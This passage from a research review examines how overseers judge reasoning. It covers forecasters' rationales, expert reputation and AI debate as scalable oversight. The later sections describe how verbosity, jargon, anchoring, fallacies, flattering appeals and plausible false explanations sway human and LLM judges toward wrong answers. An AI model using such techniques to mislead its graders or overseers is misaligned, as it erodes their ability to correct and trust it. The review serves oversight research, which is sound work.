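For a single forecast, the rationale predicted accuracy slightly better than the forecaster's past accuracy did. Both were weak predictors, since a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation. For choosing between forecasters, past accuracy was clearly better. Forecasters who revise their estimates in small steps also tend to be more accurate, and an overseer can measure the size of revisions without reading the rationales.

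The figures of 0.70 and 0.55 both partly measure how active a forecaster was, because in this analysis the researchers multiplied each forecaster's average accuracy by the share of the season's questions he or she had answered. Suppose two forecasters are both half a standard deviation better than average on the questions they answer. If one answers 90% of the questions and the other 20%, their adjusted scores are 0.45 and 0.10. If they keep the same habits the next year, the gap will reappear, even though they are equally skilled. The adjustment also favors the composite for forecasters, because the number of questions was one of the inputs used to fit it. But activity can't fully explain the composite's result, since it reached 0.51 in the first analysis without this adjustment.

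Timing also favours the reasons, because past accuracy came from the year before, while the composite came from rationales that forecasters wrote during the season it was predicting. At the start of a season, an overseer would have past accuracy but not the composite. Over the season she could build up an average composite without waiting for any outcomes, which is its main practical advantage over a track record.

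### What human readers reward

Most overseers who weight by reasons will judge the rationales themselves or ask other people to. In the last season of ACE, forecasters rated the usefulness of selected rationales from 1 to 5, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. They had already forecast the same questions themselves, so they knew the subject. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales, and calculated the composite with weights from earlier seasons only. The table gives the correlations with accuracy for this dataset and a second one.

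| Accuracy measured | Human ratings | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| ACE, forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second dataset, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Second dataset, forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In ACE, the ratings were nearly useless for telling which individual forecasts were accurate. Readers favoured longer rationales. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of word count, but length had a correlation of −0.03 with the accuracy of these forecasts. Length was a little more useful for identifying accurate forecasters, since those who wrote longer rationales on average were somewhat more accurate in the full sample (a correlation of 0.24). The earlier work on tips also found that readers favoured length, but it drew on the same rating system and so is not independent confirmation.

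The raters tended to give high marks to the patterns that went with accuracy, such as reliance on facts, and low marks to those that went with error, such as reliance on instinct. But they misjudged how much each feature should count. When the researchers estimated each feature's weight with the others held constant, length had the largest weight in the ratings but a small negative weight in accuracy. Extreme confidence had almost no weight in the ratings but the largest weight in accuracy, which was also negative. A long, factual rationale could therefore be rated highly even if it treated the outcome as certain. The raters also disagreed a good deal with each other, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two raters' marks.

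The comparison wasn't quite fair to the humans, because they saw only the rationale while GPT-4o also saw the forecast. They couldn't notice when someone described an event as unlikely and then gave it 70%. Such mismatches matter a lot to the composite, so not seeing the forecasts probably explains some of the gap between 0.07 and 0.23, though nobody has measured how much.

The second dataset, from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on teamwork, gives a better picture of human readers. Participants estimated quantities for 24 questions and rated how helpful one another's rationales were for updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 rationales, these ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did, at 0.19 against 0.16. Length was again the feature most closely related to the ratings, with a correlation of 0.53, so people can favour long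 rationales and still pick up something about accuracy.

The result might be better because the raters answered a more practical question than how well a rationale followed a checklist, or because the composite used weights from yes-or-no forecasts in another tournament. The study can't separate these explanations. The composite did better at comparing forecasters in both datasets, although its lead in ACE, 0.50 to 0.40, came from only 141 people and could be chance. Among all 409 people with at least one rated rationale, the lead was clear, at 0.42 to 0.26.

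### Bad reasons are more informative than good ones

The overall correlation hides the fact that accuracy improved with the rationale's composite score mainly in the bottom third of scores. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the 55,463 forecasts into nine equal groups by that score. In the lowest group, forecasts were on average 0.13 worse than the crowd's on the Brier scale, which is roughly the loss from saying 41% when the crowd says 20% and the event doesn't happen. By the third group, the gap had shrunk to 0.04. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three.

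This is probably because readers can find a fault in a rationale more easily than they can confirm it has none. They can see when a forecaster relies on a hunch, but a rationale with no visible faults may still depend on an outdated fact or omit the consideration that decides the question. An overseer can therefore treat a poor rationale as a reason to discount a verdict, but a good rationale is a much weaker reason to trust the verdict.

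The asymmetry was milder for forecasters. Their average accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations within the bottom third, 0.12 within the middle third and 0.08 within the top third. Good reasoning across many questions is better evidence of accuracy than a single good paragraph. The human ratings in the second dataset were an exception to the pattern for single forecasts, since they also separated better forecasts from worse ones in the middle and top thirds.

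This evidence is of little help in judging the engineer's terse critic, whose rationale was nearly empty. Karvetski and colleagues found that bad reasons are a warning sign, but they left out rationales of fewer than ten words because those explain nothing, so their results don't show whether an absence of reasons is also a warning sign.

The researchers also tested whether these measures would help an overseer who combines forecasts. For each question, they ranked the first thirty forecasts by one measure, kept the top twenty or top ten, and compared the mean or median of those with that of all thirty. Accuracy improved most when they ranked forecasters by their past accuracy or by their average composite over the season. Ranking forecasts by the composite of their own rationales helped little, especially with the median, even though this had been the best predictor of a single forecast's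 accuracy.

The asymmetry helps explain this. Ranking forecasts by single rationales removes some bad ones but can't identify the best of those that remain. The median already limits the damage from bad forecasts, because an extreme estimate moves it no further than a moderate one on the same side. Average composites did well, but they included rationales from the whole season, some written after the forecasts in the test. An overseer combining forecasts on the day wouldn't have had those.

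### Weighting experts by their reasons or reputation

The tests above select some forecasts and discard the rest, while the repliCATS project tried something closer to weighting by reasons. Its participants estimate the probability that a published finding in social or behavioural science will replicate (that a new study will find a statistically significant effect in the same direction). *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a two-day workshop in 2019, where 25 participants assessed 25 findings whose replication results were already known. They made private estimates, discussed them in groups and then estimated again.

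Analysts counted the distinct reasons each participant gave in written comments. One of the 21 methods the researchers compared weighted each estimate by this count. Another version also favored people who gave different kinds of reasons across findings. Participants who gave more reasons had better Brier scores on average, but the reason-weighted forecasts had poor Brier scores compared with the other methods and were mediocre on the other measures.

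Hanea and colleagues suggest that people talking face to face may not have typed in all their reasons. The ACE results suggest another explanation. The encouraging relationship was between people, but the main method weighted each person's judgment separately for every finding, according to how many reasons they gave for it. A thoughtful person may write little about an easy case and a lot about a puzzling one. The weights would then favour people on the cases where they are least sure. The workshop was too small to settle the matter. The differences between methods were slight, and the researchers consider none significant.

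One of the best methods in the comparison gave every forecaster equal weight. It took the simple average of their probabilities and moved it closer to 0 or 1, because such averages tend to be too close to 0.5. The researchers tuned the size of this adjustment on the same data, so the method's advantage may be smaller on other data. Still, the result shows that an overseer can sometimes gain more by changing how she combines estimates than by changing their weights.

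Overseers also judge experts by reputation, which they may form from a few remarks and a list of credentials. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well such impressions predict accuracy. They ran six workshops for people working in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then rated how well they expected themselves and each other to answer factual questions in their field. Each group answered five to ten of these questions, discussed the answers and answered again.

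People's ratings of their own expertise correlated strongly (0.68 to 0.94) with the ratings others gave them, even in groups where most participants had just met. Higher-rated people usually had more years of experience.

The ratings predicted accuracy poorly. After discussion, the correlation between a person's rating and the closeness of their answers to the truth ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 across the six workshops, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. But each workshop had only 13 to 25 people answering a handful of questions, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Combining the workshops gives an average correlation of about 0.18, with higher ratings tending to go with greater accuracy, but this falls just short of statistical significance. Reputation may therefore help predict accuracy, but much less than the participants assumed. The group's average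 answer after discussion was generally about as accurate as the first answers of its most highly regarded member, or more so.

### Can people improve their reasons without improving their forecasts?

All of these results are correlations, so they don't show whether the patterns in good rationales make forecasts better. These patterns could be habits of people who forecast better for other reasons. Rationales are also an imperfect guide to how people think, because forecasters may leave out what persuaded them, or settle on a number first and look for reasons afterwards.

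In an experiment within ACE, the organisers trained a random selection of forecasters to use comparison classes, average different estimates and avoid common errors. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group wrote longer rationales, which scored higher on statistical reasoning, use of facts and several other patterns even after the researchers allowed for length. But the two groups' accuracy differed by only about 0.01 standard deviations.

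The sample was too small to rule out a gain of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the trained group looked better in the first of the three seasons. Still, the experiment shows that people can learn to write rationales with the right features without becoming noticeably more accurate. An overseer who favoured those features would give everyone a reason to learn them. The ACE forecasters had no such reason, because the composite didn't exist when they wrote.

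The forecasters were also all human. For a person, finding a relevant comparison class takes some effort and knowledge, which may be why it goes with accuracy. A language model can add a comparison class, a few counterarguments and a cautious tone to any rationale in seconds, so these features may be weaker evidence of an AI critic's accuracy. On the other hand, an overseer can often check reasons about code immediately, whereas a forecaster's readers could only wait to see whether the talks resumed.

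## When does a judge gain from reading the arguments in an AI debate?

In an AI debate, each debater points out flaws in the other's arguments to the judge, which nobody did for the people who rated forecasters' rationales. *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal assumes that the two debaters are equally capable and that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

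Suppose an AI defends a wrong answer with a twenty-step argument. At least one step must be faulty, but a judge working alone might have to check all twenty to find it. An equally capable opponent can point out the faulty step, leaving the judge only that one to check. If the first AI defends the step with further claims, the opponent can dispute one of those, and so on until they disagree about something the judge can settle herself, such as what a payment provider's documentation says about repeat requests. This fails if the opponent can't find the fault, if the judge can't recognise it when shown it, or if a dishonest debater can make a sound step look faulty.

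The judge must rely on the arguments alone, because a track record can't help it choose between the debaters. They are usually copies of the same model, so they share one record. In many experiments, a debater defends the wrong answer only because the researchers assigned it that side. Researchers also hope to use debate on questions whose answers nobody can score.

In an early experiment, Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, coding, logic and images in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. They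 found that debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked the source text, but not consistently on other tasks. A judge who can't see the text learns something new from almost any accurate quotation. If she already has all the information, the debaters can only offer better reasoning, which she has to be able to recognise.

### One adviser or two

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared how people judge claims after a debate between two AIs and after advice from only one. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge factual claims about the disease. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. The debates lasted three rounds, both copies cited sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy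 argued for a side chosen at random.

The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The overall change in consultancy was small because large gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
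| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

Consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded about half of the judges who had started with the right one. Among those with mainstream views, only 39.5% kept the right answer. Consultants arguing for the right answer did better, persuading three quarters of the judges who had started out wrong. But more judges started out right than wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

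Consultancy also made people surer of their mistakes. Judges with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong became 20 points more confident on a 100-point scale after consultancy, and 10 points more confident after debate. The judges' final confidence had a Brier score of 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy score but worse than the debate score.

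A consultant that is wrong half the time is a low standard for debate to beat, and accuracy may not be a fair way to compare the two. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that earlier experiments used an incorrect baseline for this reason. It instead compares how well an AI does when arguing for the truth with how well it does when arguing for a falsehood. For example, one judge might believe honest consultants 80% of the time and dishonest ones 60% of the time, while a more suspicious judge believes them 30% and 10% of the time. If half the consultants are honest, both judges are right in 60% of cases. But an honest consultant is three times as likely as a dishonest one to convince the suspicious judge, and only a third more likely to convince the other. In a debate the two measures always agree, because one side's gain is the other side's loss. The difference matters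 most to developers who plan to reward AIs for convincing the judge.

### Human judges on unfamiliar subjects

Most people already had opinions about COVID-19, but few know much about the subjects Carro and colleagues chose, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one plausible but false. In a pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither copy had a text that the judge couldn't see.

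The study included 507 human judges across five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate. They chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading it and 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose by 16 points.

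The supersonic debate suggests how a novice can benefit. The debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this dispute without knowing aviation policy. In Goldman's terms, the debate replaced an esoteric question with an exoteric one and gave the judge direct justification for her answer.

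The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance with so few people. The final 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who began with a false general belief, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, a large gain that still left them below 50%.

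Some of the benefit may carry over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then judged a different pair of statements on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original pair before the debate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### What did the weighted votes weigh?

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several human judges do better than one. After the judging, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their votes. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any human procedure in the study.

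The weights came from each judge's stated confidence after the debate, so the result tests neither reasoning quality nor track record. The weighted vote was also only slightly more accurate than a simple majority. It was right in 47 of 72 groups, compared with 45 for the simple majority.

Judges' confidence somewhat predicted their accuracy. Verdicts from judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts. But confidence can easily rise without any gain in accuracy. In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate in small groups before giving a final answer. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy stayed at about 62%. An overseer who weighted their votes by confidence would have given them more influence after the discussion.

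### Weaker models as judges

An overseer with thousands of decisions to make will probably want a language model as the judge, but the results for such judges were much less consistent. Carro and colleagues first tested several models without telling them what to believe, and most already knew most of the answers. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other proprietary models changed by about three points or less. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

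To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers then instructed some judges to hold a false view of the subject and others a true one. Debate pushed both groups of Claude Sonnet 4 judges further toward their assigned views. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among those assigned the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those assigned the false one. Debate instead moved Gemini 2.5 Pro judges away from a false belief, raising their accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is hard to know how much of this reflects the arguments, because the instructions told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that ignored a good argument may simply have been following the first instruction.

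A panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 didn't gain significantly from the debate with either simple or confidence-weighted voting, and seven copies did no better than three. Making three copies discuss the debate until they agreed reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Discussion did help mixed panels, whose seven judges came from a pool of five models. Their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, and those who were wrong adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The researchers also gave each judge in the mixed panels an invented persona, so the benefit may not come entirely from using different models.

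Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when the judge learns something new from it, which would explain why it did little for models that already knew the facts. They also suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, because a judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them and a very weak one can't follow them. They never varied this gap in capability directly, so the idea remains tentative.

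### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues examined the gap between critic and judge more closely. One model wrote an answer as the *proposer*, and a second instance of the same model acted as the critic. The critic could agree or object, and the two then exchanged rebuttals. A weaker model from the same family, which had access to all the information, judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were about 980 competitive programming problems, scored by hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from example grids and producing exactly the right output grid.

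The judges were scored by *macro-F1*, the average of an F1 score for correct answers and another for incorrect answers. For correct answers, *precision* is the share of the judge's approvals that are deserved, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the judge approves. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. The F1 for incorrect answers is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 for incorrect answers is 0.

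Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 0.14 to 0.16 in three of the five model pairings. These were a large Qwen3.5 model with a smaller Qwen3.5 judge on code, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash on puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on puzzles. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. The Gemini judge wrongly approved an answer in 18.3% of all cases after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. Debate made no detectable difference in the other two pairings (gpt-oss and a smaller pair of Qwen models, both on code), although the tests could have missed a gain of about three points.

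The gains didn't come from giving judges more text. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen judges two independent consultants on the code problems, there was no clear gain with the larger models, and the smaller judge did worse.

Another debate researcher objected to macro-F1 because it favours a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly, even if the judge is only guessing. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge approved 79% of answers after debate and 86% after consultancy. Elasky and colleagues calculated that random judges with these approval rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so this bias accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.14 gain. Debate also kept its advantage when they recalculated the results using *Youden's J*. This measure adds the judge's recall on correct answers to its recall on incorrect answers and subtracts 1, so random guessing scores 0 on average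 whatever the approval rate. Debate's advantage in plain accuracy was 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing and about 11 for each of the other two.

Changing the judge's instructions affected the results more than changing the measure did. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to look for a concrete input on which the code would fail. When the researchers removed this and similar advice, the larger Qwen pairing did better at consultancy and no worse at debate, so its gain from debate over consultancy fell from 0.14 to 0.07. The sceptical prompt had apparently led the judge to reject sound answers when there was no critic.

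A later version of the study adds mathematics problems, on which debate beat consultancy in two of three pairings, including gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. But the comparison looks different when it includes a judge that read only the proposer's answer.

| Macro-F1 on mathematics | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen pairing | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
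| Smaller Qwen pairing | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

For gpt-oss, debate only undid the harm that the consultant's advocacy had caused. The smaller Qwen judge would have done better reading only the answer. But on the code and puzzle tasks where debate helped, judges also did much better with debate than with the answer alone.

All these figures depend on reliable ground truth, which was harder to obtain than the researchers expected. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to approve 90% of wrong answers after debate but only 30% when they read the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faulty tasks. One task was to list the dates in a range, including the first and last day. January 1 to January 10 should give ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote sensible code and the judge approved it, but all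 three were marked wrong. An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. A critic whose track record came from these tests would have lost marks for correct critiques on the faulty tasks.

### Checking a claim or accepting testimony

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge checks what the critic says and the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

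One programming task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes, or to report that none exists. Judging alone, the larger pairing's Qwen judge retraced the sample inputs and approved the proposer's code. The critic then objected that the code accepted sums that were too small. With three nodes, the smallest possible sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the code would also try to build trees for 3 and 4. The judge derived the limit itself, tried a case that neither debater had run and rejected the code, so its verdict no longer depended on the critic's reliability.

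The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection very differently. The critic correctly warned that a short program would fail when the input was zero. In a table of test cases, the judge wrote that the program had a special rule for zero and gave the right result, but no such rule existed. The judge dismissed the objection and approved the code with 99% confidence. Its verdict looked carefully checked, so an overseer reading only the judge's rationale could have thought it the better of the two verdicts.

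To see how common each behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the judges did some checking of their own in 91% to 100% of the cases with a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, and it seems to have relied on the critic's speech instead of checking. No human verified these labels, but the contrast is too large for small labelling errors to explain.

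Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. In principle, a critic no better than the judge could still help if it made different mistakes and the judge checked its objections.

The error rates in the study show how closely the judges followed their critics. The table gives the percentage of answers each classified correctly. The last column is for a judge that saw the answer and the critic's first speech.

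| Models and task | Judge alone | Critic | Judge with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 75.8 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Claude Opus, puzzles | 63.0 | 78.1 | 80.0 |
| Larger Qwen pairing, code | 78.3 | 89.4 | 88.7 |
| gpt-oss, code | 83.3 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Smaller Qwen pairing, code | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.4 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge ended up within two points of the critic's own accuracy, so an overseer who skipped the judge and adopted the critic's verdicts would have done about as well. The critic's ability seems to have limited how well the judge could do after debate. When a stronger judge replaced the Qwen judge in the larger pairing, macro-F1 without debate rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but macro-F1 after a full debate rose only from 0.83 to 0.84.

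The judges also did badly when the critic was wrong. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. It fell from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pairing. Part of the drop comes from question difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, which the judge would also find hard. Models from the same family may also make correlated errors. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts.

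In the three successful pairings, the exchange of arguments rarely changed the judge's verdict, which was the same after the critic's first speech as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. If lies are hard to sustain under questioning, as Irving's premise suggests, later rounds should have exposed some of them. But this was a weak test of the premise, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and nobody had trained either model to win debates. The results are better evidence of the value of one independent critique, which also takes less computation than a debate.

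When a judge defers to a better critic, it relies on the critic's competence, and the critic's argument matters only because it persuades the judge to defer. Deferring can be sensible, but how sensible depends on the critic's record. When the larger pairing's Qwen critic rejected a program, the program was wrong 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the smaller pairing's critic. A judge relying on the critics' word should have given the first critic's objections more weight, but neither judge had these figures.

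Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test the critic and judge on a sample of tasks with known answers before relying on debate. This means the overseer still needs a track record, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. If she has no such sample for the questions she cares about, she can't tell whether the critic is worth deferring to, and the case for debate depends on whether the judge can check the arguments. She can test this on easier problems by giving the judge critiques she knows are wrong and counting how many it rejects. A judge that passes may still start deferring to the critic when problems are too hard for it to check.

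## Why can a wrong argument look better than a right one?

An overseer who can't check an argument has to judge it by what she can see, such as its length, its vocabulary and how sure it sounds. A critic can add words, jargon and confidence to a wrong argument as easily as to a right one. She also can't tell from the argument whether the critic left something out or wrote its reasons to fit a verdict it had already reached.

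### Longer and more confident explanations

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, measured how length affects a review's ratings when its content stays the same. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and padded them without adding new content, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They asked 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference to each rate one review, either original or padded. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. The padded reviews also got higher marks for covering everything a review should.

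Forecasters' ratings of one another's rationales also rose with length, but a longer rationale may contain more information. In Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, the longer reviews contained no more information, and the raters knew the field and had the paper in front of them. But their ratings didn't affect any real decision, so they may have read less carefully than they otherwise would. Goldberg and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which editors rated reviews of a manuscript with planted flaws. The ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws a reviewer had found, so raters do notice substance as well as length.

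In the same study, authors rated reviews of their own papers 1.4 points lower when the review recommended rejection than when it recommended acceptance, even though the researchers had matched the reviews for length and for the ratings other people gave them. An overseer who hopes the work will pass may have the same bias.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect of length on people reading a model's explanations. In one experiment, 179 people saw answers from three older models to exam and trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The longest explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong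 ones. The measure was the *AUC*, the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Readers scored 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Explanations that sounded sure also made readers more confident. This isn't always a mistake, because the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. When the researchers kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers got better at telling right from wrong. Confident wording is therefore useful evidence if it varies with the critic's accuracy, but not if the critic always sounds sure.

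In a smaller study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Rhetoric in a debate with a known answer

None of these readers had an opponent to warn them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric also works on people judging a debate. It used four detective puzzles with known solutions. One language model argued that the real culprit was guilty, and another accused an innocent suspect, the one whom readers of the puzzle had suspected most. Each side gave one speech presenting the facts, one arguing its case and one rebutting the other side. Both could use the whole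 story but could not invent evidence.

The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They used four techniques:

- anchoring, which rearranges the evidence so that an early impression dominates;
- fallacies, such as presenting two options as the only ones;
- jargon, which adds technical-sounding language without adding substance;
- verbosity, which makes the speeches longer.

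Each technique was applied to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, producing 64 rewritten debates in addition to the four originals.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the techniques moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, that side would win about 59% of the time, whether or not it was right. The estimates for single techniques were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, and the experiment can't show which technique works best. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so the verbosity estimate doesn't isolate the effect of length.

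The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues selected the debates for their power to mislead. Six language models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise, they had it rewritten again. A dishonest critic could screen its arguments the same way, so the figure may still be realistic for an adversary.

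The opponent was also at a disadvantage because the researchers left its speeches unchanged from the original debate. It could not point out fallacies or explain the jargon, which debate depends on opponents to do. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to loaded arguments than of how well debate can protect them.

The puzzles were hard to solve from the debates, so style could have a large influence on the judges. They named the culprit only about half the time overall, with 63% accuracy when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so it's hard to say how much of that gap came from the order and how much from the puzzles.

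Recognizing a technique may have protected some judges from it. About 30% correctly identified which side had used one, and they believed that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But judges were asked about this after giving their verdicts, and those who already disbelieved a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Physical evidence may be a better guide, or the judges who used it may have been better at puzzles.

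### Rhetoric and LLM judges

Language model judges have this problem too. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 LLM judges on wrong solutions to mathematics problems from six benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the solutions with deliberate errors, and the researchers then added persuasive remarks that had nothing to do with the mathematics. These remarks led all 14 judges to give some wrong solutions higher scores. The table shows the results for four of the judges, a total of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. The average rise covers only the combinations in which the score went up.

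| What the added remark appealed to | Combinations with a higher score | Average rise in those |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own earlier decisions | 22 of 24 | 3.55% |
| Approval by an expert | 18 of 24 | 2.49% |
| The effort put into the solution | 23 of 24 | 2.34% |
| The judge's role as a logical evaluator | 20 of 24 | 2.33% |
| Agreement by most people | 11 of 24 | 1.41% |
| The judge's vanity | 16 of 24 | 1.21% |
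| Pity | 7 of 24 | 0.89% |

These effects are mostly small. The largest was an 8% rise in GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on one benchmark, from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. GPT-4o was the least affected judge, and its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. Larger models were not much harder to sway, and combining techniques made the effect stronger. Instructing the judges to resist persuasion only partly reduced it. The judges are all old models now, and newer ones may not be swayed by such crude appeals.

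The scores before any persuasion are more worrying. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions average scores between 3.88 and 4.40 out of 5, and the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B gave them between 2.62 and 3.64. Some partial credit may have been fair, since a solution with one slip can be mostly right, but a judge that gives a wrong solution more than 4 out of 5 can be misled with little or no flattery.

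A more recent paper, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), suggests that misleading explanations often work without rhetoric. It tested judges that evaluate answers about images, using explanations written with 41 misleading techniques. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique contained, and their ratings agreed closely. The ratings barely correlated with how badly each technique misled the judges (no more than 0.04 in either direction). An overseer who removes flattery and appeals to authority may therefore still be left with a plain, plausible and false explanation.

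### Reasons written after the verdict

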